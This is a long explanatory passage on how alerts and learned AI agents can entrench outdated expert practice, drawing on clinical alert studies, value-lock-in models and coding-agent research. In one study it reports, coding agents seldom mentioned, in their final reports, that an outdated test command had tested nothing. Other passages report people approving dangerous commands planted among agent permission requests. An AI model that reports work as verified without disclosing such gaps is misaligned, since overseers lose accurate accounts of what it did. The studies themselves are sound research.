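Zimmer, Zagari and colleagues (2026), in *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts*, report one of the largest increases in cephalosporin use, at three hospitals in Rochester, New York. They studied the patients doctors would worry about most, whose records listed anaphylaxis, a closing throat or another serious reaction to penicillin. All of them needed an antibiotic for a purpose where a cephalosporin was the first choice. Before the hospitals removed the warning, 27.1% of 118 patients received one. Afterwards, 66.7% of 117 did, and none had a recorded allergic reaction to it. The hospitals had also updated their guidelines and order forms and trained their staff, and the study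 had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from removing the warning.

Montefiore, a hospital system in New York, removed its warning about giving cephalosporins to patients labelled allergic to penicillin. Miller, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the Impact of Penicillin Allergy Cross-Reactivity Alert Removal on Antibiotic Prescribing* that cephalosporins then rose from 27.8% to 37.8% of these patients' antibiotic orders. After the change, 4,388 of them received 24,643 doses, and one had a mild reaction. A hospital in Iowa limited the warning rather than removing it. Schneider, Percival and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the safety of increased outpatient cephalosporin use* that the number of warnings fell by 92% and outpatient cephalosporin prescribing rose by 8%. Adverse events went from 0.036% to 0.058%, a difference well within chance.

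Some hospitals never had the warning. In *Antibiotic prescribing for cellulitis in the absence of penicillin-cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts*, Challen reports on New Zealand hospitals without it, where 484 of 729 patients with a penicillin allergy label and cellulitis, a skin infection, got a cephalosporin as their first treatment. None of the 484 had anaphylaxis.

The weakest result comes from six hospitals around St. Louis that silenced the warning for patients with less serious reactions. In *Impact of silencing automated penicillin cross-reactivity alerts on perioperative antibiotic prescribing*, Durkin, Nordman and colleagues (2025) report that cefazolin use among labelled patients having four kinds of surgery rose only from 33% to 39%. The main analysis found no significant change in the trend, but another analysis, which allowed for staff training in the preceding three months,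 did find one. A similar change in Omaha, Nebraska, had a much larger effect. In *Perioperative cefazolin prescribing rates following suppression of alerts for non-IgE-mediated penicillin allergies*, Bogus, McGinnis and colleagues (2024) report that cefazolin use in labelled surgical patients rose from 49.6% to 74.3%.

The gap between St. Louis and Omaha suggests that the software was only one reason the old practice persisted. A study that Challen summarises suggests the same. A US health system introduced new order forms in all departments but trained only the medical ones. The use of full-dose penicillins and cephalosporins rose from 58% to 68% there but did not rise in surgery or obstetrics. If an agent has spent two years drafting ten-day courses for a whole ward, correcting the agent may not be enough to change the ward's practice.

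Three of these studies tracked infections after surgery in labelled patients, and two also counted kidney injuries, a known risk of vancomycin. For Omaha, the table covers the five types of surgery for which the researchers checked patients' charts.

| | Share receiving the preferred drug | Infections after surgery | Kidney injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bogus and colleagues (Omaha)** | 34.7% → 68.9% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 10.6% → 7.4% |
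| **Durkin and colleagues (St. Louis)** | 33% → 39% | 2.9% → 4.0% | not reported |
| **Zimmer and colleagues (Rochester)** | 27.1% → 66.7% | 4.2% → 0.9% | 3.4% → 8.5% |

None of the differences in infections is statistically significant, and they go in different directions. The Rochester figures are based on very few people. Infections fell from five to one after the change, and kidney injuries rose from four to ten. Six of those ten patients were also taking vancomycin, and Zimmer and colleagues didn't check for other common causes of kidney injury, so they draw no conclusion from the rise.

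Studies of this size could hardly have found a benefit. Durkin and colleagues cite earlier research linking a penicillin label to 50% more infections after surgery. Suppose cefazolin removes that whole excess, cutting a patient's risk from 3% to 2%. About 6 in every 100 labelled patients in St. Louis switched to it, so the infection rate for the whole group would have fallen from 3% to 2.94%. The study included only about 930 labelled patients. Its failure to find fewer infections is therefore weak evidence that switching had no benefit, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how many infections the old warning caused.

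### How often doctors gave in

Zimmer and colleagues counted which drugs patients received. In *Clinician Alert Interactions and Antibiotic Exposure in Beta-Lactam Allergic Patients*, Foster, Quartuccio and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians at the same medical centre responded to warnings. Before the hospital suppressed the warnings, clinicians overrode 57.5% of them. Afterwards, more patients with beta-lactam allergies received a beta-lactam antibiotic, with no increase in injections of epinephrine, the emergency treatment for anaphylaxis.

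The 42.5% is only a rough measure of the warning's influence. Some clinicians will have backed out of an order for another reason, such as noticing they had the wrong patient. Others may never have started the order because they knew a warning would appear, and a count of warnings can't include them.

It's also hard to say whether the physician would give in to her agent as often. She has just read a trial in favour of five days, which gives her a better reason to override than a surgeon who half remembers the 10% figure. A ten-day course is also unlikely to frighten her the way an allergic reaction would. But Healio reports that many clinicians also cite the risk of a lawsuit when they avoid cephalosporins in these patients, and she might worry about the same thing if she overrode a flag and her patient relapsed. A message that five days isn't how she normally practises would also be true,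 and at the end of a long shift that could be enough to make her doubt herself.

### The cost of delay

Four quantities determine how much a wrong flag costs while it lasts:

$$\text{cost of delay} = n \times m \times b \times s$$

Here n is the number of cases per month, m is the number of months before someone corrects the agent, b is the benefit per case of the new practice over the old one, and s is the share of flags that the expert obeys. The benefit can be in any unit that suits the work, such as days of treatment, infections or money. If the new practice turns out to be worse, b is negative and the delay protects people.

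For the physician, suppose that eight patients with typical pneumonia arrive each month, that the hospital takes a year to correct her agent, and that she obeys 42.5% of its flags, as the Rochester figure would suggest. Each obeyed flag adds five days of antibiotic:

$$8 \times 12 \times 5 \times 0.425 = 204 \text{ days}$$

That is 204 unneeded days of antibiotics across about 41 patients. If the agent blocked the orders and she had no way around it, s would be 1 and the total would be 480 days. If it only drafted ten-day orders, s would be the share of drafts she meant to change but let through.

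To estimate harm rather than just extra days of antibiotic, she would need to know how many patients suffer from the additional five days. If it were one in 50 (an invented figure), her agent would harm about one patient in the year, and neither she nor the hospital would be likely to notice. If 500 physicians across a health service used similar agents and changed their practice in the same way, about 400 patients would be harmed, and still no ward might notice.

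The Kaiser results lack one part of the formula, the benefit per case. Macy and colleagues' data give a fair idea of how many courses the warning diverted in a year, which is the number of cases multiplied by the share of warnings obeyed. But they found no measurable benefit per case, so the total can be counted only in courses of the wrong drug, not in infections or deaths. The physician's case does have a benefit to count, provided that five days of treatment cures as many patients as ten, because each day she avoids is a small gain in itself.

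Kaiser's southern region could also end its delay with a single decision, because the warning was a rule that someone had written down and could delete. With a learned agent, the delay may depend on the expert's own behaviour. Suppose nobody at the hospital corrects the physician's agent, and it stops flagging five-day courses only when its record contains 20 of them. Each time she obeys a flag, the record gains another ten-day order instead. With eight patients a month, the delay in months is then

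$$m = \frac{20}{8 \times (1 - s)}$$

and the cost depends on s twice over, because obeying more flags adds to the number of patients affected each month and also to the number of months.

| Share of flags she obeys | Months until the agent adapts | Unneeded days of antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 11 |
| 42.5% | 4.3 | 74 |
| 90% | 25 | 900 |
| 100% | never | no limit |

The more the expert trusts the agent, the more damage it does when it is wrong about her improvement. If she obeys it 90% of the time instead of 42.5%, she obeys roughly twice as often, but the damage is 12 times as large. The threshold of 20 orders is arbitrary, and a different one would change the totals but not the pattern.

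## How do obsolete methods outlast the reasons for them?

The physician's agent in the last example would adapt once its record held 20 five-day orders. An agent that also drafts her orders could take far longer, because every ten-day draft she lets through goes into the record as new evidence of her standard.

Suppose the agent drafts whichever order length is more common in her record. The record starts with 192 ten-day orders from two years of treating eight patients a month. She now wants five days for every patient, but she is busy and corrects only 70% of the drafts. An average month adds 5.6 five-day orders and 2.4 ten-day orders, so the five-day orders gain 3.2 a month and take five years to catch up. If she corrected every draft, they would take two years. If she corrected fewer than half, they would never catch up.

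Using fewer past orders helps the agent switch, provided she corrects enough of its drafts. An agent that looked only at her last 50 orders would switch after about four and a half months if she corrected 70% of its drafts. If she corrected only 30%, it would probably keep drafting ten-day orders.

In this example, she knows what she wants but fails to enter it every time. Years of seeing ten days on the screen might also change what she thinks is right.

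### An expert and an agent that hold each other back

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this second effect mathematically. The three Google DeepMind researchers studied what happens when AI assistants both learn and influence people's values. Their subject is social values, but the same equations can describe a professional standard.

The model has three main quantities. V is what the user values now, M is the assistant's model of those values, and E is the set of values that would best suit current conditions. For the physician, V is her standard, M is the learned standard, and E is the best practice according to current evidence. Without the influence of other people and random variation, two equations describe how V and M change:

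$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V)$$

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda(V - M)$$

In the first equation, she learns from the evidence at rate w, while the agent pulls her towards M, its model of her, with strength α. In the second, M moves towards her current standard at rate λ. Because M is a running average of her past standards, the agent pulls her towards what she used to think.

Now let best practice advance at a constant speed v. After a while, V and M also move at speed v, each a fixed distance behind. For M to move that fast, the second equation requires V − M = v/λ. Putting this into the first equation gives

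$$v = -\frac{\alpha v}{\lambda} + w(E - V)$$

and therefore

$$\text{lag} = E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Tomašev and colleagues derive the same result in a slightly different form. Without an agent, α is zero and the expert's lag is v/w, so the agent multiplies the lag by 1 + α/λ. The table shows the resulting lag for a physician who would be one year behind the evidence without an agent.

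| The agent | α | λ | How far behind she is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 1 year |
| Default settings in the simulations | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 years |
| Learns more slowly | 0.1 | 0.02 | 6 years |
| Never updates | equal to w | 0 | another half a year every year |

The formula would divide by zero in the last row, but the first equation still works. M now stays fixed while E moves on, and the two pull her equally hard. She ends up following the midpoint between them, which moves at half the speed of the field. After ten years, she is about five years behind.

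She would have trouble noticing any of this from the number of the agent's drafts she has to correct, because that number reflects only the gap between her standard and the agent's model. The gap settles at v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. Two agents that learn at the same rate will therefore disagree with her by the same amount, even if one has no influence on her and the other is keeping her six years behind.

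This lag also doesn't require reward lock-in. The agent in these equations gains nothing by keeping her as she was. It slows her down only because it learns from her past behavior while influencing what she does now.

The researchers also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, with social influence and random variation restored. The stronger the assistants' pull, the worse the users' values suited their conditions. After a sudden change in conditions, users whose assistants had a strong pull took longer to recover, especially when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1.

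In one simulation, an extreme change came at step 30. Users with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with an α of 0.5 were still badly adapted when the run ended at step 150. They kept using their assistants because people in this model judge an assistant by how closely it matches their own values, and both were out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". The name may be too strong, since they also prove that users eventually catch up after a single change if the assistant keeps learning. By their equations and default settings, the gap at an α of 0.5 would halve about every 90 steps, so the 120 steps after the change were too few to close it.

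The lag grows if the agent also controls what the expert hears about the world, for instance by summarising medical journals for her. In an extension of the model, she learns partly from M instead of E. If half of what she learns comes from M, and w has its default value of 0.05, the slow-learning agent multiplies her lag by 14.5 instead of six.

These numbers aren't forecasts, because they depend on α, which the paper doesn't estimate for any real assistant. The model also assumes that E always moves in the right direction, as its developers acknowledge. If E stood for the ward's habits and the whole ward were cutting corners, the same lag would protect her patients.

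### When many people share one system

The lag can spread from individuals to a whole profession, because guideline writers pay attention to what experienced doctors already do. Tomašev and colleagues add this to their model by letting E move partly towards the users' average. If it does so at the same rate as users learn from E, this dependence cuts the field's speed to one half without agents, and to one seventh with agents that multiply everyone's lag by six.

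*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how a population could become stuck on a false belief. In the model, an AI system and a group of people all estimate an unknown number from their own noisy measurements. The system combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. Each person treats that report as independent evidence, even though it already includes their own earlier estimate, so they count the same evidence twice. The system then learns from their new, overconfident estimates, and everyone counts the same evidence again.

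Whether the group reaches the truth depends on its size and on how much people and the system trust each other. Let N be the number of people plus the one AI system. The system gives each person's estimate a weight λ<sub>1</sub>, and each person gives the system's report a weight λ<sub>2</sub>, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. (This λ has nothing to do with the learning rate above.) The group is certain to miss the truth if

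$$(N - 1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

and certain to reach it otherwise. With 100 people, it's enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1. One physician with her own agent is much safer, since λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> alone would have to exceed 1, which means that at least one of the two weights must be above 1. A single agent shared by every physician in a large hospital would need far less trust to cause the same problem.

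The researchers also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from an online debate forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, their opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority.

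The researchers' real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were, and found that the trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could study. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When they followed individual heavy users, only two of their six measures showed a significant fall.

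Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. It concerns populations talking to a general chatbot, and people can come to discuss fewer ideas without believing anything false. We can infer little from it about an agent that has learned from one expert, but it is a reason for a hospital to be careful about training every physician's agent on everyone's accepted drafts.

### What people keep after the system has gone

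All these models assume that a system's suggestions change what people think, not just what they do while the suggestion is on the screen. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, tested this with 86 medical students. The students looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. They had learned a simple rule based on which colour was more common, and had shown in practice that they could apply it.

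Half the students then classified 60 images with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was always right except on images with 40% dark and 60% light cells, where it was always wrong. The other students worked alone. Afterwards, both groups classified new images without advice.

| | With AI advice in the first part | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors on the affected images, first part** | 35% | 1% |
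| **Errors on the affected images, after the advice had stopped** | 26% | 1% |
| **Evenly split images classified the way the AI's errors would suggest** | 76% | 39% |

Most of the effect remained after the advice stopped, and it spread to evenly split images that the system had never classified for the students. They had a correct rule and could see the cells for themselves, yet many seem to have picked up a second rule from the system's answers. The good advice also had a lasting but tiny effect. On the other images, the students who had received it made almost no errors, compared with 2% in the other group.

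The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. They did the second part straight after the first, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts for months. An experienced physician sees whether her patients recover, and she may be harder to influence. Kaiser's doctors prescribed far more cephalosporins in the year after the allergy warning disappeared, so people can drop a system's rule fairly quickly. Still, if her agent has led the physician to think of ten days as normal again, switching it off may not immediately restore her own view.

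### Tight glucose control

Doctors can keep using an obsolete method even without an AI agent. *De-adoption* means giving up a practice after evidence shows that it is useless or harmful, and one of the best-documented failures of de-adoption concerns blood sugar control in intensive care.

In 2001, a trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that fewer surgical intensive care patients died when staff kept their blood glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL. According to NEJM Journal Watch, critical care organisations then pushed hard for early adoption in both medical and surgical units. The medical blog EMCrit says the trial led to many guidelines and hospital protocols, although it took place at a single centre and staff knew which treatment each patient received. The Leuven researchers couldn't repeat their result in their own medical unit. In 2009, a larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, found that tight glucose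 control increased deaths.

In *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015) studied how American hospitals responded to the Leuven and NICE-SUGAR trials, using records of 353,464 patients in 113 intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients had glucose in the tight range on their first day. After it, that share grew by 1.7% of its value each quarter, which would have brought it to slightly over 25% by 2009, and it did not fall after NICE-SUGAR.

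Local protocols are a more plausible cause of this than outdated official advice. *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients*, a position statement from the Brazilian Diabetes Society, notes that two American medical associations changed their recommended glucose target in 2009 in response to the trial. But staff go on following a local protocol until someone rewrites it. The harm was also hard to see, because it took a large trial to detect the extra deaths. The staff of one unit could have used tight control for years without noticing that it was killing some of their patients.

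Niven and colleagues didn't test these explanations. They also recorded each patient's most extreme glucose level on the first day, not the level staff were aiming for, and some patients will be in the tight range whatever staff do. Dangerously low glucose, the main risk of too much insulin, became 22.4% less common immediately after NICE-SUGAR. Staff may have become more careful with insulin even though the share of patients in the tight range stayed the same.

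*Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* reports that intensive care units there, by contrast, had never adopted tight control, despite the recommendations of the time. They had no tight control to abandon, so their practice changed only slightly after NICE-SUGAR, towards looser control.

If agents had learned from American intensive care doctors' work between 2005 and 2008, the agents would still have drafted tight targets in 2010 and might have flagged looser ones as sloppy. This would have strengthened a habit that was already hard to break.

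### Old functions in new code

Programmers build much of their software from libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. When a library's maintainers find a better way to do something, they often mark the old function as deprecated. It still works, but programmers should stop using it because a later version will remove it. In PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, *torch.lstsq* replaced *torch.gels* in 2019 and was itself replaced by *torch.linalg.lstsq* in 2021.

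Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, first measured how often language models use functions that have since been replaced. They gave seven models, including GPT-3.5, the beginnings of 28,125 real functions to complete. When a model used either the old function or its replacement, it used the old one 25% to 38% of the time. The surrounding code strongly affected this rate, which was 70% to 90% in code written for the old function and 9% to 18% in code written for the new one.

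The models mostly continued in the style of the existing code. They had also been trained on public code full of deprecated functions, and often had no information showing that a function was out of date. The problem tended to be worse when the old and new functions appeared in similar code, because the model then had fewer clues about which to use. The physician's agent would have the same difficulty, because a patient who should get five days looks like the patients who used to get ten.

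Those models are now very old, and there appears to be no published figure of this kind for the strongest models of late 2026. The more recent studies measure related things:

- In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), AI systems updated programs to run with different library versions. The method that used current functions most reliably succeeded on 80.49% of tasks if deprecated functions counted as correct, but only 50.00% if they didn't.
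- Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, told 11 small or older models about recent library changes and asked for example programs. About three quarters of the programs tried to use the change, and only 42.55% of those ran. Full documentation raised this to 66.36%. Many failures had nothing to do with old habits, such as inventing functions that don't exist.
- Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, compared models' knowledge of library functions that had changed with their knowledge of ones that hadn't. GPT-5.5 scored 86.1 on changed functions and 92.3 on stable ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.4 and 89.3. Telling the models which version of the library to use didn't help.

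Newer models do better, but the gap hasn't closed. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that the problem can be hard for an agent to notice because a model that doesn't know a function has changed will often use a familiar one that still works. The program runs without errors, so the agent has no reason to look anything up.

People are no better at this. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers eventually replaced only 22% of outdated function calls. Models then learned from code that still contained the rest. If new models train on code written by current ones, software will have the same loop as the physician's record, on a much larger scale.

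### Instructions that nobody corrects

Many coding agents read a text file of instructions at the start of each session, much like an agent that loads a file of one expert's methods. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a file is out of date. They found three real software projects whose files each contained an instruction that had once been right. One gave a command for running tests, another gave the location of some code, and the third explained how to add a component. Then they had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix bugs in these projects, with the old instruction left in place, corrected or removed.

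The agents used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and the outdated procedure in 55 of 80. They never used the outdated location, because none of those tasks required it. An old instruction does no harm until a task requires it, so it can stay in a file for a long time before anyone has a reason to notice it.

The agents fixed the bug in almost every run, whichever version of the file they had, so the results looked fine even when they followed an old instruction. But the old test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests, and the way the agents entered it made the computer report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the old command, its first check of the repair tested nothing. Sonnet usually worked this out and ran the real tests, which took about two extra steps per run.

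No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs or suggested that anyone should. Agents followed an outdated instruction in 133 runs, and only 21 of those ended with a report that mentioned the problem. The researchers had asked only for a bug fix, so the agents weren't disobeying anyone, but every later session would start with the same wrong instruction. The projects' maintainers had missed the mistakes too, editing the three files 2, 13 and 4 times after the instructions became outdated without correcting them.

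Correcting the outdated instruction worked in every run. When it was deleted instead, agents still looked in the old folder in 20 of 80 runs, because they guessed its location from how the rest of the code was organised. If the physician deleted "ten days" from her agent's file, the agent could similarly infer it from two years of old orders, so she would do better to replace it with "five days".

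## Why do experts stop heeding the agent's flags?

People tend to pay less attention to warnings that are usually wrong, so how a physician responds to her agent's next flag will depend partly on how accurate the past ones were. The earlier estimates of the harm from delay instead assumed that she obeys a fixed share of them. If she stops reading the flags, the agent no longer holds back her improvements, but it also stops protecting her patients when her practice slips.

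Suppose the agent checks all her orders, not just those for pneumonia. In a typical month, 40 orders depart from the learned standard, and 4 of those departures are erosion. A broad agent flags all 40. A selective agent flags 10, including 3 of the 4 cases of erosion. An agent's *precision* is the share of its flags that point to erosion.

| | Broad agent | Selective agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Flags a month** | 40 | 10 |
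| **Flags that point to erosion** | 4 | 3 |
| **Precision** | 10% | 30% |
| **Share of flags she examines** | 25% | 80% |
| **Cases of erosion she catches** | 1 | 2.4 |

If she recognises erosion whenever she examines a flag, the last row comes from a simple product:

$$\text{erosion caught} = \text{cases of erosion} \times \text{share flagged} \times \text{share of flags examined}$$

She catches 4 × 1 × 0.25 = 1 case of erosion with the broad agent and 4 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 2.4 with the selective one, so the selective agent protects her patients better even though it is less sensitive. To catch as much erosion with the broad agent, she would have to examine 60% of its flags, or 24 a month, compared with 8 for the selective agent.

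This result depends on the invented figures for her attention. If she examined only a quarter of the selective agent's flags, as with the broad agent's, she would catch 0.75 cases a month, and the broad agent would be better. The case for fewer flags therefore depends on whether people pay more attention to warnings when more of them are right.

### Precision depends on how common erosion is

The same agent can be precise with one expert and imprecise with another. Let p be the share of departures that are erosion (the base rate), s the share of erosion that the agent flags, and f the share of evolution that it flags by mistake. Then

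$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

For the selective agent, s is 75% and f is 7 out of 36, or about 19%. Both stay fixed in the table, and only the physician's slip rate changes.

| Cases of erosion among 40 departures | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 7.6 | 9% |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| 20 | 15 | 3.9 | 79% |

A careful physician therefore gets worse flags than a careless one, even from an identical agent.

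The agent's precision also falls when the expert improves. Once she starts ordering five-day courses for her eight pneumonia patients each month, she departs from her record eight more times a month, and all eight departures are evolution. These orders are so far from her record that the selective agent may flag every one. It would then raise 18 flags a month, with still only 3 correct, and its precision would fall from 30% to 17%. She might then pay less attention to a correct flag about a different drug.

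*Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* reports figures for a similar problem, using simulated alarms from a model that predicts when cancer patients' symptoms will get worse. For nausea, the base rate was 9.2% and the precision of the alarms was 28.5%, close to the invented 10% and 30%. But the alarms caught only 34.5% of the cases, less than half the selective agent's 75%. Fewer flags help only if the agent is good at choosing which ones to keep. If the physician's agent caught 34.5% of erosion and she examined 80% of its flags, she would catch 1.1 cases a month, barely more than with the broad agent.

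Designers often choose the broad approach anyway. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe" habit in safety-related work, where designers set alarm thresholds very low so the system misses as few dangerous events as possible. Most of the alarms are then false. Such low thresholds would be sensible if someone checked every alarm with equal care.

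Overall accuracy can also mislead designers. The selective agent judges 32 of the 40 departures correctly, or 80%. An agent that never raised a flag would be useless, yet it would judge 36 of them correctly, or 90%.

### Clinicians and their alerts

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and nearly 1,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. These alerts came from ordinary clinical software, not from an agent that had learned each clinician's practice. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted the advice in fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

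Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. The likelihood of accepting a given reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. If the physician's attention fell as steeply with each additional flag, three more flags per visit would reduce the share she examines from 80% to 27%, about the difference between the two agents in the example.

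After overriding a drug warning once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient during the year, compared with 58.4% after accepting it the first time. The physician's agent might seldom repeat an objection about one patient, but it could raise the same one for every new patient with pneumonia.

Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another rather than varying the number of reminders, so those who received more may have differed in other ways, although the analysis adjusted for how ill their patients were. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so a heavy workload alone doesn't explain the result.

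Attention doesn't always fade with time, either. Ancker and colleagues found no general decline in acceptance of six newly introduced reminders, though they cite a trial in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) studied an American health system's warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these warnings each year from 2020 to 2024. Apparently, clinicians can keep paying attention to a warning for years if they think it is useful.

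Other results fit that explanation. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports on 24,849 drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened the alerts to minimize unimportant ones. Clinicians there accepted 40%, compared with under 1% of the drug warnings in New York. MedAware, the learned prescribing monitor described earlier, also raised few alerts, and clinicians acted on nearly half of them. These places differ too much for a clean comparison, but in each case clinicians responded more often to a system with fewer or better-chosen warnings.

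### Experiments with false alarms

After many false alarms, people can respond more slowly or less often, which laboratory researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites several studies that found it. Laboratory researchers can control how often a warning is wrong, which hospitals can't easily do. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people's average trust rating was 3.14 for a more reliable adviser and 2.30 for a less reliable one. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compares 15 care providers who used default alarm settings with 15 who used settings adjusted to each patient's condition. The adjusted settings produced fewer alarms, and the providers responded to more of them.

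The effect doesn't always appear. In an experiment described in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people looking for hazards in road scenes ignored a sound that sometimes warned them, whether it was highly reliable or not. The paper also cites driving studies in which people complied about equally often despite different rates of false alarms. In one earlier study, false alarms even helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

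That last result suggests a drawback of the selective agent that the example leaves out. The physician might come to assume that unflagged departures are fine and stop checking the 30 that the agent lets through, one of which is erosion. With the broad agent, the absence of a flag would mean only that she had done the usual thing.

People can also keep following a system when it is wrong. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that participants followed automated advice on 68% of the trials where it was wrong. That was only slightly below the 74.6% for a set of trials where following the advice improved their results. Participants who trusted the system more tended to comply more, but trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance. So asking the physician whether she trusts her agent would be a poor way to find out how often she follows its advice.

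*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research suggesting that people may do worse with an automated aid than without it if the aid is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time. The broad agent, which treats every departure as erosion, is far below that threshold because it is right in about 10% of cases. The selective agent is above the threshold, with an overall accuracy of 80%, even though most of its flags are wrong. A designer therefore can't use a threshold for overall reliability to determine how many false alarms the physician will tolerate.

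### Approving what a coding agent does

Coding agents provide newer evidence, though the roles are reversed and the person checks the agent. A coding agent may ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Approving these requests again and again is much like repeatedly dismissing an agent's flags.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan for its work. They may think harder about the larger decision. Most individual commands are also safe, so approving nearly all of them could be correct.

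Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic checker to replace most of the requests, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the researchers had planted the dangerous command, so they knew that every approval of it was a mistake.

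Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved by default. But 76.6% looked more closely when a request was to write or delete something or to gain wider access. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

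Some people eventually stop the requests altogether. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of 16 users, 13 had chosen "Always Allow" to get rid of the prompts, and only 3 read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. If the physician could turn her agent off, enough false alarms might lead her to do so, and she would lose the correct flags too.

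Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. The warning also applies to an agent that learns from the physician's overrides. If she dismisses ten flags without reading them and one correctly identified a slip, the agent could learn that the slip is part of her standard. Her fatigue would then make the agent less likely to flag similar slips.

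### An override may be correct

A high override rate can result from accurate judgment as well as from fatigue. If only 10% of flags are right, an expert who examined every flag and judged each one correctly would override 90% of them.

Park, Chae and colleagues (*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, 2022) checked this against patients' records from a Seoul hospital's emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 medication alerts to decide whether each was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

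| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Reviewers couldn't judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant alert (28)** | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| **Irrelevant alert (354)** | 8 | 340 | 6 |

The doctors overrode 355 alerts, and 340 of those overrides were justified. They overrode relevant alerts less often than irrelevant ones (96%), so they weren't dismissing everything blindly, but they still overrode 54% of the relevant alerts.

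Park and colleagues drew these cases from 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, and chose roughly equal numbers that the computer log had recorded as overridden and not overridden, so the percentages don't describe the hospital's alerts in general. The reviewers agreed only modestly about whether a doctor's response was appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports less favourable results. Its reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

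An override also doesn't prove that a warning had no effect. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts, most often because they wanted to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. Yet 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alerts received care in line with the recommendation, compared with 34.6% in the other group. Some doctors apparently dismissed the alert and acted on it later.

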